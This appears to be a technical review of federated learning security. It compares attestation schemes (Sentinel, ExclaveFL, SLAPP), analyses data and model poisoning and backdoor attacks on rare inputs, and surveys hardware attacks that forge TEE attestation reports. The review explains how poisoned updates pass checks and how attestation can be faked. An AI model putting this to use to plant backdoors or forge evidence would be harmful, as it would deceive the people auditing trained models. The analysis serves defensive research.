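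The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because every attack in the experiment broke the rules for control flow or variables while the program was running, which is what Sentinel monitors. Once the aggregator had excluded all the attackers, it averaged only honest updates, so there was no backdoor to measure. No attacker ran the correct program on mislabelled pictures. Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel also mitigates data poisoning, but a dataset poisoned before the program loaded it would become read-only in its poisoned state. They also don't state how many of the 100 clients were malicious, which makes the strength of the attacks hard to judge.

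Some of the figures for untargeted attacks are doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report that Krum reached accuracies of 88.5 and 84.0 percent on CIFAR-10. No other method got above 69 percent on that dataset, and Krum itself reached at most 50.5 percent under the other attacks. Both numbers are close to Krum's results on the easier Fashion-MNIST under the same attack (88.3 and 85.5), so they may be copying errors. Zhang and colleagues also write that Sentinel achieved the highest accuracy under untargeted attacks, but even without the two odd results, taking the median of the updates was slightly more accurate than Sentinel in three of the eight settings.

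The overhead measurements come from Raspberry Pi computers that made one pass over 64, 128 or 256 examples, with and without the recorder. Recording increased training time by 8.7 to 20 percent and memory use by less than 1 percent. The aggregator took 2 to 6 milliseconds to check a log.

The logs grew in proportion to the number of examples, reaching 119 kilobytes for 256 pictures with the larger image model. In the main experiment, a client with CIFAR-10 data made five passes over 500 pictures. At the same rate, it would send a log of about 1.2 megabytes every round. This is manageable for a server but might matter for the underwater sensors and satellites that Zhang and colleagues mention as possible clients.

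### ExclaveFL

A complete log of instructions does not identify the dataset a client used or show what the aggregator did with the update. An auditor with only launch-time reports would have to repeat the whole training to check the final model, and two honest runs may not produce identical models. ExclaveFL, which Guo and colleagues published in November 2026, instead records every step.

The system divides a training job into tasks, such as training, adding noise for privacy, averaging and updating the global model. Each task runs in its own protected machine. After each task, the machine's attestation mechanism signs a record that contains the measurement of the code and a hash of every input and output. The record proves that this code turned these inputs into these outputs at least once.

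Datasets are too large to hash again at every access, so the client stores its dataset on a disk protected by a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes with a single root hash at the top. The machine can check each block of data against the tree as it reads it. The root hash, combined with a random number, serves as a commitment to the whole dataset. This lets an auditor check, without seeing any of the data, whether the client used the same dataset throughout.

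Guo and colleagues also want to avoid relying on secrets in a TEE's memory, since attackers have repeatedly read them. They propose a protected area called an exclave. The machine's owner may be able to read everything in it but cannot change anything. The only secret is the attestation key, which stays in a separate security processor, so a client that reads its own exclave learns nothing that would help it sign a false record.

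This works well for a client, which already knows its own data. If the aggregator used it, the operator could read each client's update, so clients who want privacy would also need secure aggregation. Guo and colleagues say the two can be combined.

Exclaves don't exist in hardware yet. On AMD's server processors, a protected machine communicates with the security processor using secret keys in its own memory. Exclaves would instead use a memory page that only the exclave and the security processor can access, which requires changes to AMD's proprietary firmware that Guo and colleagues could not make. In their prototype, a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip, signs the records. It runs with higher privileges than the training code, but it shares the CPU's caches with programs that an attacker may control, which they acknowledge leaves a risk. Their experiments therefore measure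 the design's speed but don't test its main security advantage.

### One round with two clients

An auditor assembles the signed records into a graph. It discards any record with an invalid signature, and then connects two records wherever an output of one has the same hash as an input of the other. In symbols, record $y$ links back to record $x$ if

$$\mathrm{in}(y) \cap \mathrm{out}(x) \neq \emptyset .$$

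Suppose clients A and B each clean their dataset with an agreed filter, train on the result and send an update. If we leave out the privacy noise, an honest round produces six records. The short labels stand for hashes.

| Task | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A cleans its data | raw data $a_0$ | clean data $a_1$ |
| B cleans its data | raw data $b_0$ | clean data $b_1$ |
| A trains | model $w_0$, data $a_1$ | update $a_2$ |
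| B trains | model $w_0$, data $b_1$ | update $b_2$ |
| Aggregator averages | updates $a_2$, $b_2$ | average $g$ |
| Aggregator updates the model | model $w_0$, average $g$ | model $w_1$ |

The graph has five links. Each client's cleaning step links to its training step, both training steps link to the averaging step, and the averaging step links to the new model.

Now suppose B cleans its data but then trains on a different dataset, $x$. Its training record lists $w_0$ and $x$ as inputs. No cleaning record has $x$ as its output, and no task uses $b_1$, so B's two records are not linked. The auditor can tell that B swapped the dataset but not whether $x$ was poisoned. If the job had no cleaning task and B had not registered a commitment beforehand, the auditor would have nothing to compare $x$ with in the first round and would notice only if B changed its dataset later.

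Suppose instead that B is honest and the aggregator ignores its update. The averaging record then lists only $a_2$. The code is correct, all the signatures are valid and every record is true, but no record lists $b_2$ as an input, so the graph doesn't have the shape that a job with two clients should have. The auditor has to know how many clients to expect, because a dishonest aggregator might also hide B's records. If B kept copies, it can use them to show that it computed $b_2$, but the copies, like a signed update, don't prove that $b_2$ reached the aggregator.

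Model replacement is also visible, because if B trains honestly but then sends +29.1, the averaging record will contain an input that no training task produced.

Guo and colleagues list five claims that an auditor can check in this way:

| Claim | Example of a violation | Evidence in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone ran the agreed code | The aggregator uses a different averaging rule | A code measurement that is not on the accepted list |
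| Nobody altered data between tasks | Someone changes an update on the network | A missing link |
| Clients added the privacy noise, and the aggregator counted all contributions | A client skips the noise, or the aggregator drops an update | Missing records or links, or links in the wrong place |
| The datasets stayed the same | A client adds examples between rounds | A new dataset hash |
| Clients cleaned their datasets as agreed | A client trains on unfiltered data | A training input that the filter did not produce |

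Because the graph continues from round to round, it provides another check on the aggregator. Both clients' next training records should list model $w_1$ as an input. If the aggregator sends one of them a doctored model, as in Pasquini and colleagues' attack on secure aggregation, the hashes won't match.

### Detection after the fact

ExclaveFL slowed training by 5 to 11 percent compared with no protection, across the six models that Guo and colleagues tested. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds. The GPT-2 job took 11,897 seconds instead of 10,721, and about 60 percent of the extra time went to coordinating the separate machines and moving the model between them. Using a small language model to filter toxic text out of each client's dataset added another 2 percent. All of these tests ran in a single company's cloud with at most four clients.

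In return for this overhead, the participants can detect deviations but cannot prevent them. Guo and colleagues assume that an attacker may control all the software on its own machine, so it can always send a bad update or refuse to produce records. If the auditor examines the graph only at the end of training, every model since the bad update may contain its effects. The participants might then have to retrain from the last clean round.

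The records could be checked during training. In a test with artificial records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, an auditor took 19 seconds to verify the signatures and build the graph, or about 0.02 seconds per round. An honest aggregator could easily check each client's records before averaging and exclude updates with missing or false records, as Sentinel's aggregator does. A dishonest aggregator could skip the check, so the clients or an outside auditor would have to examine each round's graph before accepting the next model.

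## What if the attested program trains on poisoned data?

A client can run the right program and still send a harmful update, because the program learns whatever is in its data. The attestation of that update will still be correct.

Take a small model that judges whether a film review is positive. It has one weight for each word, and it turns the sum of the weights in a review into a probability $p$ that the review is positive. For a single review, the gradient for the weight of word $j$ is

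$$(p - y)\,x_j ,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the label is "positive" and 0 if it is "negative", and $x_j$ is 1 if the review contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Ten clients each take one training step on a positive review that contains the word "superb". The model is undecided, so $p = 0.5$, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. Nine honest clients move the weight of "superb" by $-0.1 \times (0.5 - 1) = +0.05$. The tenth has relabelled its review as negative, so it moves the weight by $-0.05$. The average is +0.04 instead of +0.05.

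The tenth client passes every check described so far. It signs with its own key, its hardware reports an accepted measurement, and Sentinel's log and ExclaveFL's graph would both look normal. The label is a single digit in a file, and none of these records show whether it fits the review.

### What a dataset commitment adds

ExclaveFL makes each client commit to one dataset before training, so an attacker can't adapt by swapping its data between rounds. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes model poisoners, who see the current model and can optimise their updates for each round, from attackers who only plant data and usually can't. A malicious client that feeds data to an attested program falls in between, because without a commitment it may be able to read each new global model and choose fresh data to suit it. Adapting matters because an example's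 gradient depends on the current weights, so an example that does great damage in round 1 may do little in round 50.

A commitment also helps if someone discovers a backdoor later. An investigator can ask the client to open the commitment, and the client can't substitute a cleaned-up dataset, though opening it reveals the data.

But the client in the example would commit to the wrong label. Commitments also suit a hospital's archive better than a phone, whose owner types new text every day. If the aggregator lets clients add data during training, they can add poisoned data.

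### Filtering inside the attested program

An attested program can check data before training on it, as ExclaveFL does with its filter for toxic text. Such a program could also reject duplicates, impossible values or datasets above an agreed size.

Such a filter is weak because it runs on the client's own machine. A client with a copy of the filter can test poisoned examples beforehand and commit only to those that pass. A filter that compares labels with the model's own predictions would catch the relabelled review only if the model already associated "superb" with praise. It might also reject honest examples that the model has yet to learn from, such as the kangaroo pictures.

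Removing every wrong label would not be enough either. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) note that institutions that inspect their data this way should consider clean-label poisoning, in which every example has a plausible label but training on the examples still causes the model to make errors.

### Proofs that begin at the sensor

A system can record how the client obtained its data instead of judging the data itself. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) presents SLAPP, a system for small devices that train on readings from their own sensors. It extends proof of execution, an earlier technique in which a device proves that a particular function ran from start to finish after the verifier asked for it and produced the reported output. The earlier proofs covered only functions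 that took no outside input and kept no data from previous runs. Local training needs both outside input and saved data, because it starts from the aggregator's model and uses readings that the device has gathered over days.

SLAPP relies on TrustZone-M, a feature of many cheap ARM chips that divides the chip into a secure and a normal part. A small trusted program and its signing key sit in the secure part, where ordinary software can't change them. The sensor and training code runs in the normal part. The aggregator sends three kinds of signed request:

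1. **Setup.** The device empties its training dataset.
2. **Collect.** The device reads its sensor once and adds the reading to the dataset. The aggregator repeats this request for every reading.
3. **Train.** The device trains on the dataset with the weights and settings that the aggregator has sent.

For each request, the trusted program checks the signature and a counter, turns off interrupts so that no other software can step in, and hashes the code in the normal part. It then starts the requested function. Before the function uses the dataset, the trusted program hashes the dataset and compares the result with the hash it stored after the previous request. When the function has finished with the dataset, the trusted program stores the new hash. Finally, it signs

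$$\sigma_k = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_k}\big(H(h, O)\big), \qquad h = H(M, F, I, c),$$

where $M$ is the code in the normal part, $F$ is the requested function, $I$ is its input, $c$ is the counter and $O$ is the output. For a training request, $I$ contains the global weights and $O$ is the client's new weights.

The dataset starts out empty, only approved code can add to it, and any other change breaks the match with the stored hash, so it should contain only sensor readings by the time of training. A plain commitment can't establish this. The aggregator never sees the readings. In separate tests, the researchers altered the dataset before training and the trained weights before they reached the aggregator. SLAPP detected both attacks.

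The test hardware was a development board with 256 kilobytes of memory and an ARM Cortex-M33 processor running at 110 megahertz. It trained a network with a single layer of eight neurons to forecast electricity demand one hour ahead, using 120 hourly readings. Each reading took about 0.7 seconds to record, nearly all of it spent on hashing the code, and training took about 3.8 seconds. With datasets of 2 to 10 kilobytes, the proof added about 2.6 percent to a training time of 23 seconds. This shows that the method is practical on very cheap devices, though with a tiny model.

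Forecasting also suits the method because the next hour's reading serves as the label. With a photo, a person usually has to supply a label such as "bird", and proof that the camera took the picture doesn't show that the person labeled it honestly.

### An honest sensor and a staged scene

Even without human labels, an attacker can poison the data by changing what a sensor measures. Someone who wants the model to expect high electricity demand at three in the morning can run heaters at that hour for a few weeks. The meter measures the current correctly, the approved code stores the readings, and the proof is valid. *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning* (2024) gives the example of stickers on road signs, which a car's camera would record accurately.

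Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude such attacks and hardware tampering from their threat model. They claim that SLAPP separates poisoned from authentic data without errors, but this can only apply to data that an attacker alters through software. They suggest adding robust aggregation to defend against physical attacks.

SLAPP still makes a large attack harder. Many households own the same model of device, so one software flaw may let an attacker take over thousands of devices remotely, but staging a scene takes some physical access to each sensor's surroundings.

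### What an attacker loses by having to use data

If attestation works, it turns a model poisoner into a data poisoner. In the film-review model, this is a real restriction. Since $p$ lies between 0 and 1, one step on one review can't move a weight by more than $\eta$, so a client that takes $S$ steps can change a weight by at most

$$|\Delta_j| \le \eta S .$$

In the earlier example of model replacement, the attacker sent +29.1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the attacker would need at least 291 steps to produce an update that large, and in practice many more, because the steps shrink as the model fits the false labels. The attested program can also cap the number of examples and passes, which limits $S$.

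Shejwalkar and colleagues make a similar point with the function $\max(x, y)$. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no dataset can produce a gradient of 50, but a model poisoner can submit 50 directly.

Large neural networks don't have such a simple limit, and some theoretical results suggest that a skilled attacker loses very little by being restricted to poisoning data. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that data poisoning can reproduce every gradient attack in certain personalised systems, where each client ends up with its own version of the model. The proof applies when a client's version is guaranteed to fit its data once it has enough of them, because an attacker can then supply enough data to fit the model it wants. So the conjecture of Avent and colleagues, that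 model poisoning is strictly more powerful than data poisoning, doesn't hold everywhere. However, the attacker may need a lot of data, and a cap on dataset size would hinder it.

Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, extended the comparison to neural networks. They started from a malicious gradient and searched for training examples that would produce it, with a technique normally used to reconstruct private data from gradients. In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1 percent of the data reduced a network to random guessing. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) considers a more restricted attacker, who can change only the labels.

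These results describe what the strongest data poisoner might do. Cruder attacks have done much less damage in tests with many clients.

### Accuracy losses in production settings

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of them from Google, argued in 2021 that most earlier experiments had assumed far too many malicious clients. Attacks in the literature often needed up to 25 percent of all clients to be malicious. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones.

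"Back to the Drawing Board" assumes that a model poisoner could control at most 0.01 percent of the clients in a phone system. The attacker would have to buy phones at about 25 dollars each and unlock them, or rent or build a network of hacked ones. They would also have to avoid Google's security services and keep their code compatible with an app that changes often. The paper assumes a higher limit of 0.1 percent for data poisoning because it doesn't require breaking into the phones.

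They simulated 34,000 clients for handwritten characters (FEMNIST), 1,000 for photographs (CIFAR-10) and 5,000 for shopping records (Purchase). Each round used 25 or 50 of them. The attacks were untargeted, and the data poisoners trained on large amounts of mislabelled data. With plain averaging, the model reached these accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1 percent of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01 percent of clients |
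|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

On these figures, forcing the attacker to poison data instead of model updates would reduce the accuracy loss by 2.2 to 8.9 percentage points, even though the data poisoner has ten times as many clients. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution. The table uses the figures from the paper's introduction, but the paper's results section reverses the order for FEMNIST, with losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. It is also unclear what the model-poisoning figure for CIFAR-10 represents, because 0.01 percent of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

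A norm bound, which shrinks every update that exceeds a fixed length, gave most of the same protection without special hardware. With the bound in place, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point on any of the three datasets at the assumed shares of malicious clients. If those shares are right, attestation can add very little protection against untargeted attacks on phone systems.

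Shejwalkar and colleagues also recommend capping the size of each client's dataset, which they call a highly effective defence against data poisoning. Their attackers had 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned examples each, whereas an honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Attestation could help enforce the cap, because an aggregator that never sees the data can't do so by itself.

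For institutions, they found that data poisoning had no effect even with plain averaging. But in that experiment the institutions were honest, and the poison came from a small share of their users. When Tertulino and colleagues had two of ten hospitals reverse their labels, the model did worse than guessing, on average. An attested training program would not have helped, since those hospitals could have run it unchanged on the reversed labels.

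Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical among institutions, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. If they are right, the attack that attestation prevents is least likely among institutions, where attestation is easiest to deploy. Their argument is weaker against a dishonest member than against an intruder, because a bank that wants to cheat its competitors already controls its own servers.

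### Planting a backdoor with data alone

All those losses come from untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the most advanced defences of the time.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, give a useful comparison of what an attacker can do with and without scaling its update. One attacker among 100 clients trained on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures with a small pattern in the corner. The attack began once the global model had converged, and the researchers tried it on four image datasets:

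| Attack | Average attack success rate on each dataset |
|---|---|
| One round, ordinary update | 0.1 to 2.7 percent |
| One round, update multiplied by 100 | 98.9 to 99.8 percent |
| 200 rounds, ordinary updates | 85.9 to 99.4 percent |

An attested program would prevent the multiplication but not the ordinary updates. The attacker would then need many rounds instead of one. (The threat model also lets the attacker change training settings, so some of the success with ordinary updates might depend on that.)

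Whether an attacker gets that many rounds depends on the system. The attacker in this experiment took part in every round, which is normal for a hospital but not for a phone. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, calculate that if the aggregator picks 10 percent of clients at random each round, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row. In the rounds the attacker misses, updates from honest clients partly undo its work.

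### Backdoors on rare inputs

Honest clients can undo a backdoor only if their own data contradict it. Wen and colleagues explain that backdoors on unusual inputs succeed more often because other clients have little influence on those predictions. In one of their test cases, the attacker puts negative labels on positive tweets that mention the film director Yorgos Lanthimos.

The film-review model shows why this works. If only the attacker's reviews contain the word "Lanthimos", then $x_j = 0$ in everyone else's data, and their gradients for that word are zero. At $p = 0.5$, the attacker moves the weight by −0.05, which averaging over ten clients reduces to −0.005, but no other client moves it back. If the attacker takes one gradient step in every round and the other words in the review cancel out, the predicted probability that the review is positive falls from 50 percent to about 10 percent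 after 1,000 rounds. A norm bound would make no difference, because each update is small.

A model poisoner can make a backdoor last longer. Wen and colleagues designed an attack that simulates what honest clients will do in later rounds and chooses an update they are unlikely to overwrite. In one test, the attacker contributed 100 of about 20,000 updates, all in the first 500 rounds and within a norm bound. At the end of training, the attack still succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an older attack that ignored the other clients. An attested client couldn't run this optimisation in place of normal training, so attestation may shorten the life of a backdoor even where it can't prevent one.

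Attackers who poison data can also refine their attacks. *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates* optimises the trigger so that normal training on the poisoned data produces an inconspicuous update. In its experiments, 5 percent of the clients were malicious, and they all ran the normal training program. The paper argues that TEEs on clients would make data poisoning the primary threat. A dataset commitment would hinder an attacker who wants to keep adjusting the trigger as the model changes, but not one who chose a good trigger beforehand.

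### Tests from 2026

Most of these experiments are several years old, and researchers still disagree about how dangerous data poisoning is. A review, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), cites evidence that attacks using mislabelled training examples can be largely ineffective in federated learning because averaging dilutes their effect. The attack in Zhao and colleagues' language-model experiment was also much weaker when only a few clients held poisoned data.

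Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data under conditions closer to practice. The aggregator picked 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, between 1 and 10 percent of the clients were malicious, and some devices were slow or lost their connection. Attackers could not scale their updates. The aggregator used plain averaging, like most of the 14 federated learning platforms the researchers reviewed. These conditions resemble a system with attested clients, except that some of the attacks change the update in ways other than scaling.

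Several of the attacks worked almost everywhere under idealised conditions, but under practical conditions success depended heavily on the dataset and fluctuated from round to round. Several attacks still succeeded on images and text. On a set of shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at only one share of malicious clients, and the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed there, which an operator would notice. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, three attacks stayed weak however many clients the attacker controlled, while the one that targets rare inputs remained effective throughout and reduced the model's ordinary accuracy comparatively little.

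## How can a valid attestation be false?

A client that poisons its data can send only updates that the attested program produces from that data. If the client can falsify the attestation, it can send any update, along with a report that passes every check.

The report $\rho = \mathrm{Sign}_{ak}(m, c, d)$ is good evidence about an update only if several things hold. Nobody outside the hardware may know the attestation key $ak$. The hardware has to record the measurement $m$ correctly and keep the program isolated afterwards. The private key that belongs to $d$ has to stay inside the TEE, and the aggregator needs an up-to-date list of accepted software. Each condition can fail separately:

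| What fails | What the aggregator receives | What a dishonest client can do |
|---|---|---|
| The attestation key leaks | A forged report with a valid signature | Claim to run the approved program on any computer |
| The client can change the recorded measurement | A real report with a false measurement | Run its own program under the approved program's hash |
| Isolation breaks after launch | A real report that was true at launch | Change the weights or the update in memory |
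| The key for the connection leaks | A real report from the right machine | Send updates from outside the TEE as if they came from inside |
| Nothing ties the report to the machine that did the work | A real report from another machine | Train on unprotected hardware |
| The list is out of date | A real report for software with a known flaw | Exploit the flaw |

### Stolen keys

Suppose a client has extracted the attestation key from its own server. It sets $m$ to the approved program's hash, $c$ to the aggregator's challenge and $d$ to the hash of a public key that it created on an ordinary laptop. Then it signs the report with $ak$. The certificates lead back to the manufacturer, the challenge is new and the measurement is on the list, so the aggregator opens an encrypted connection to the laptop. The client then sends the +29.1 from the model replacement example.

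The same key can sign any number of reports, so an attacker who compromises one server could use its key to attest to a thousand fake clients. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer's certificate ties even a stolen key to the processor it came from. The aggregator can therefore limit the damage by accepting only one client per processor, which means the attacker needs a separate server for each fake client.

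A thief who gets only the session key, which protects the connection to the aggregator, can do less but is harder to detect, because the report is genuine and only the update comes from elsewhere. An aggregator could require a new session key and a new report every round, so that a stolen key would work for only one round, but this would not stop a client that can repeat the theft.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

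In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that made stealing such keys much cheaper. In each, the attacker opens a server and inserts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but on current servers the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and, in some cases, work out a secret from them. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that Intel accepted the weaker encryption to raise the limit to a terabyte.

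The affected products are Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, and Nvidia Confidential Computing. SGX protects individual programs, TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, and Nvidia Confidential Computing extends the protection to GPUs. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

| Attack | Memory | Affected products | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
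| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation key, forged reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Nvidia Confidential Computing | Under $1,000 | Stolen keys, forged reports, GPU work outside the TEE |

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that changes how memory responds instead of only watching it. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test network of the Secret blockchain, which then sent them the secret it derives its keys from.

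TEE.fail extended WireTap to newer machines. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues took a key from a server that had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", so a verifier would have had no reason to distrust it. With the stolen key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, and the Ritual developer puts the time required at about 15 minutes.

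On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report stealing AMD's attestation key. The result likely differs from Intel's because, according to Sakurai, Intel's TEEs keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can access them. In federated learning, TEE.fail would therefore let a client with an Intel server forge the attestation report. A client with an AMD server could use the attack to steal the session key tied to a genuine report.

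### A real report from another machine

Nvidia's GPUs sign their own reports, but a protected virtual machine on the CPU normally attests to the GPU's connection to the rest of the computer. After forging the CPU's report, Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, a programming notebook and a language model interface, without TEE protection, and both passed Nvidia's attestation.

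In federated learning, this would allow substituted compute, which is work done with a different program, model, dataset or machine from the one claimed. A client could claim to have run the prescribed training on an attested H100 when it had run its own program on an unprotected card. Chuang and colleagues attacked blockchain systems and a toolkit for running software in TEEs, and nobody has shown this with a federated learning system. But any client that trains on attested GPUs relies on the same combination of CPU and GPU reports.

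The connection between a machine and its verifier can have a similar weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarises work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. Sardar's team tested seven ways to tie a report to a connection. None prevented relay attacks, in which a verifier checks a genuine machine's report but communicates with an attacker's machine. An attacker could then submit updates in an honest hospital's name.

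Sakurai considers the danger narrower. If the report contains only the aggregator's challenge, anyone who can obtain a genuine report can pass it on. If it also identifies the connection's certificate, as in better designs, the attacker needs a leaked private key as well. But after TEE.fail, a design that depends on private keys staying secret offers little reassurance.

### Replies from the manufacturers

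None of the companies offered a fix for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of the company's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update to the processor's internal code could not fix the memory encryption, so the weakness will last as long as the affected hardware.

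After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel recommended an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which gives extra protection against interposers that redirect memory addresses. It also advised anyone who relies on a report to find out who controls the machine.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) disclosed an attack that partly works despite this mode. An interposer drops some of the processor's writes to memory, and the processor keeps using old data because it cannot check whether memory is current. The parts cost $159. The device works on DDR5 at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 attacks had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

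DDRop fits the case of a dishonest client particularly well. With the stronger mode switched on, an attacker could no longer interfere with other people's virtual machines. But the researchers could still start their own virtual machine with any program inside, and overwrite its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. The hardware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. This is enough for a client to pass off its own training program as the approved one. The client doesn't need to steal a key, so a search for leaked keys wouldn't detect the attack.

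Intel and AMD again replied that an attack requiring physical access falls outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attack has more limited consequences for AMD, and forged reports were demonstrated on Intel's TDX.

### Flaws that need no physical access

Some failures come from flaws in firmware or in the processor's design, which an attacker can exploit through software alone. The manufacturer can often fix these flaws, but the fix only protects a verifier that rejects attestations from unpatched devices.

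Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. The attack used malicious motherboard firmware to interfere with SEV-SNP during startup, so the machine reported that its protection was active when it wasn't. The researchers could then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, and the attack succeeded every time. They confirmed it on Zen 5, and AMD issued firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

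A client owns its motherboard and can install any firmware, including the old version with the flaw. The aggregator therefore has to check the version of the processor's security firmware and reject anything older than the fix. Otherwise, a dishonest client can use the published attack despite AMD's fix.

*New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw that affects a program after launch. The owner of an AMD server can use StackWarp to redirect a program inside a protected virtual machine without reading its memory. In a federated client, the approved program could start correctly, earn a true report, and then do something else. Researchers at Germany's CISPA institute also used StackWarp to recover a private key from a single faulty signature, so a session key could leak this way too.

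AMD released its main StackWarp updates in July and October 2025, before the disclosure in January 2026, but fixes for some embedded processors were not scheduled until April. An aggregator with clients on those processors would have had to exclude those clients for about three months or accept a publicly known flaw.

### When the client owns the witness

In federated learning, the aggregator wants evidence about a client, but the client often owns the machine that produces that evidence. Such a client already controls the operating system, and it can open the server unobserved at any time to install an interposer. This is harder in a rented data centre, where the customer wants protection from the provider that owns the machines. A technician there would have to get past guards and cameras, and the provider has a business to lose.

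Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects to manufacturers excluding physical attacks, because physical access is "exactly the threat model" that these products should address. Intel replies that it documented the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Google also excludes physical attacks from the threat model of its data-centre system, where it owns the machines. A group of hospitals or banks would find that exclusion harder to defend, because it would leave out physical attacks by a dishonest member, the attacker whom client attestation is supposed to control.

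Attestation still has some value for clients. Malware that takes over a hospital's server remotely can't install a circuit board, so attestation with current firmware still makes the attack harder. A dishonest hospital could also reverse its labels without tampering with hardware, so it would attempt a physical attack only if it wanted something that data poisoning can't achieve, such as inserting a backdoor in one round. If the aggregator also enforces a norm bound, an attacker gains less by forging the report.

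All four physical attacks target server processors, so they have more bearing on institutions than on phones.

### Checking where the machine is

Since the hardware can't withstand attacks by its owner, several remedies are meant to establish who the owner is. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The aggregator checks the ordinary attestation report and then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the certificate. A report from a processor in someone's home would fail, even if that person had stolen the processor's attestation key. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

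Other schemes serve the same purpose:

- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its Intel machines.
- AMD issues special attestation keys to cloud providers.
- Data Center Execution Assurance links the TEE to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. This can take 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds the TPM's own weaknesses.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance sends people to confirm that a processor is where its operator claims, and records the result in a shared registry.

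All of these depend on the organisation that vouches for the machine. If a hospital signs for its own server, the certificate proves that the server belongs to the hospital. This stops outsiders from impersonating the hospital but doesn't show that the hospital itself is honest, and Sakurai explicitly leaves attackers inside the organisation out of scope.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), which concerns audits of private software, recommends that a neutral third party host the machine when one side has an incentive to cheat. Hospitals could do this by renting confidential virtual machines from a cloud provider, and this would probably do more than any other remedy to make a client's attestation believable. But they would have to move medical records to the provider's data centre, and many institutions choose federated learning to avoid moving their data. De Meulemeester and colleagues also note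 that someone could still gain access to a server in a data centre, for example through corrupt technicians, tampering during delivery or legal compulsion.

### Admission lists, integrity-only designs and several vendors

A simpler measure is to accept only registered machines. According to the Ritual developer, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards. Federated learning among institutions usually works this way, since the members know one another. A register limits how many machines an attacker can bring and makes it possible to expel them. It can't show that a registered machine's attestation is true, so a client that used DDRop on its own registered server would still pass.

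ExclaveFL's integrity-only design is a sensible response to TEE.fail, which works by reading secrets. But it assumes that the owner can't change the memory, and Battering RAM, DDRop, Fabricked and StackWarp all undermine that assumption in some way. ExclaveFL would also suit Intel's current TEEs poorly, because they keep their attestation key in main memory.

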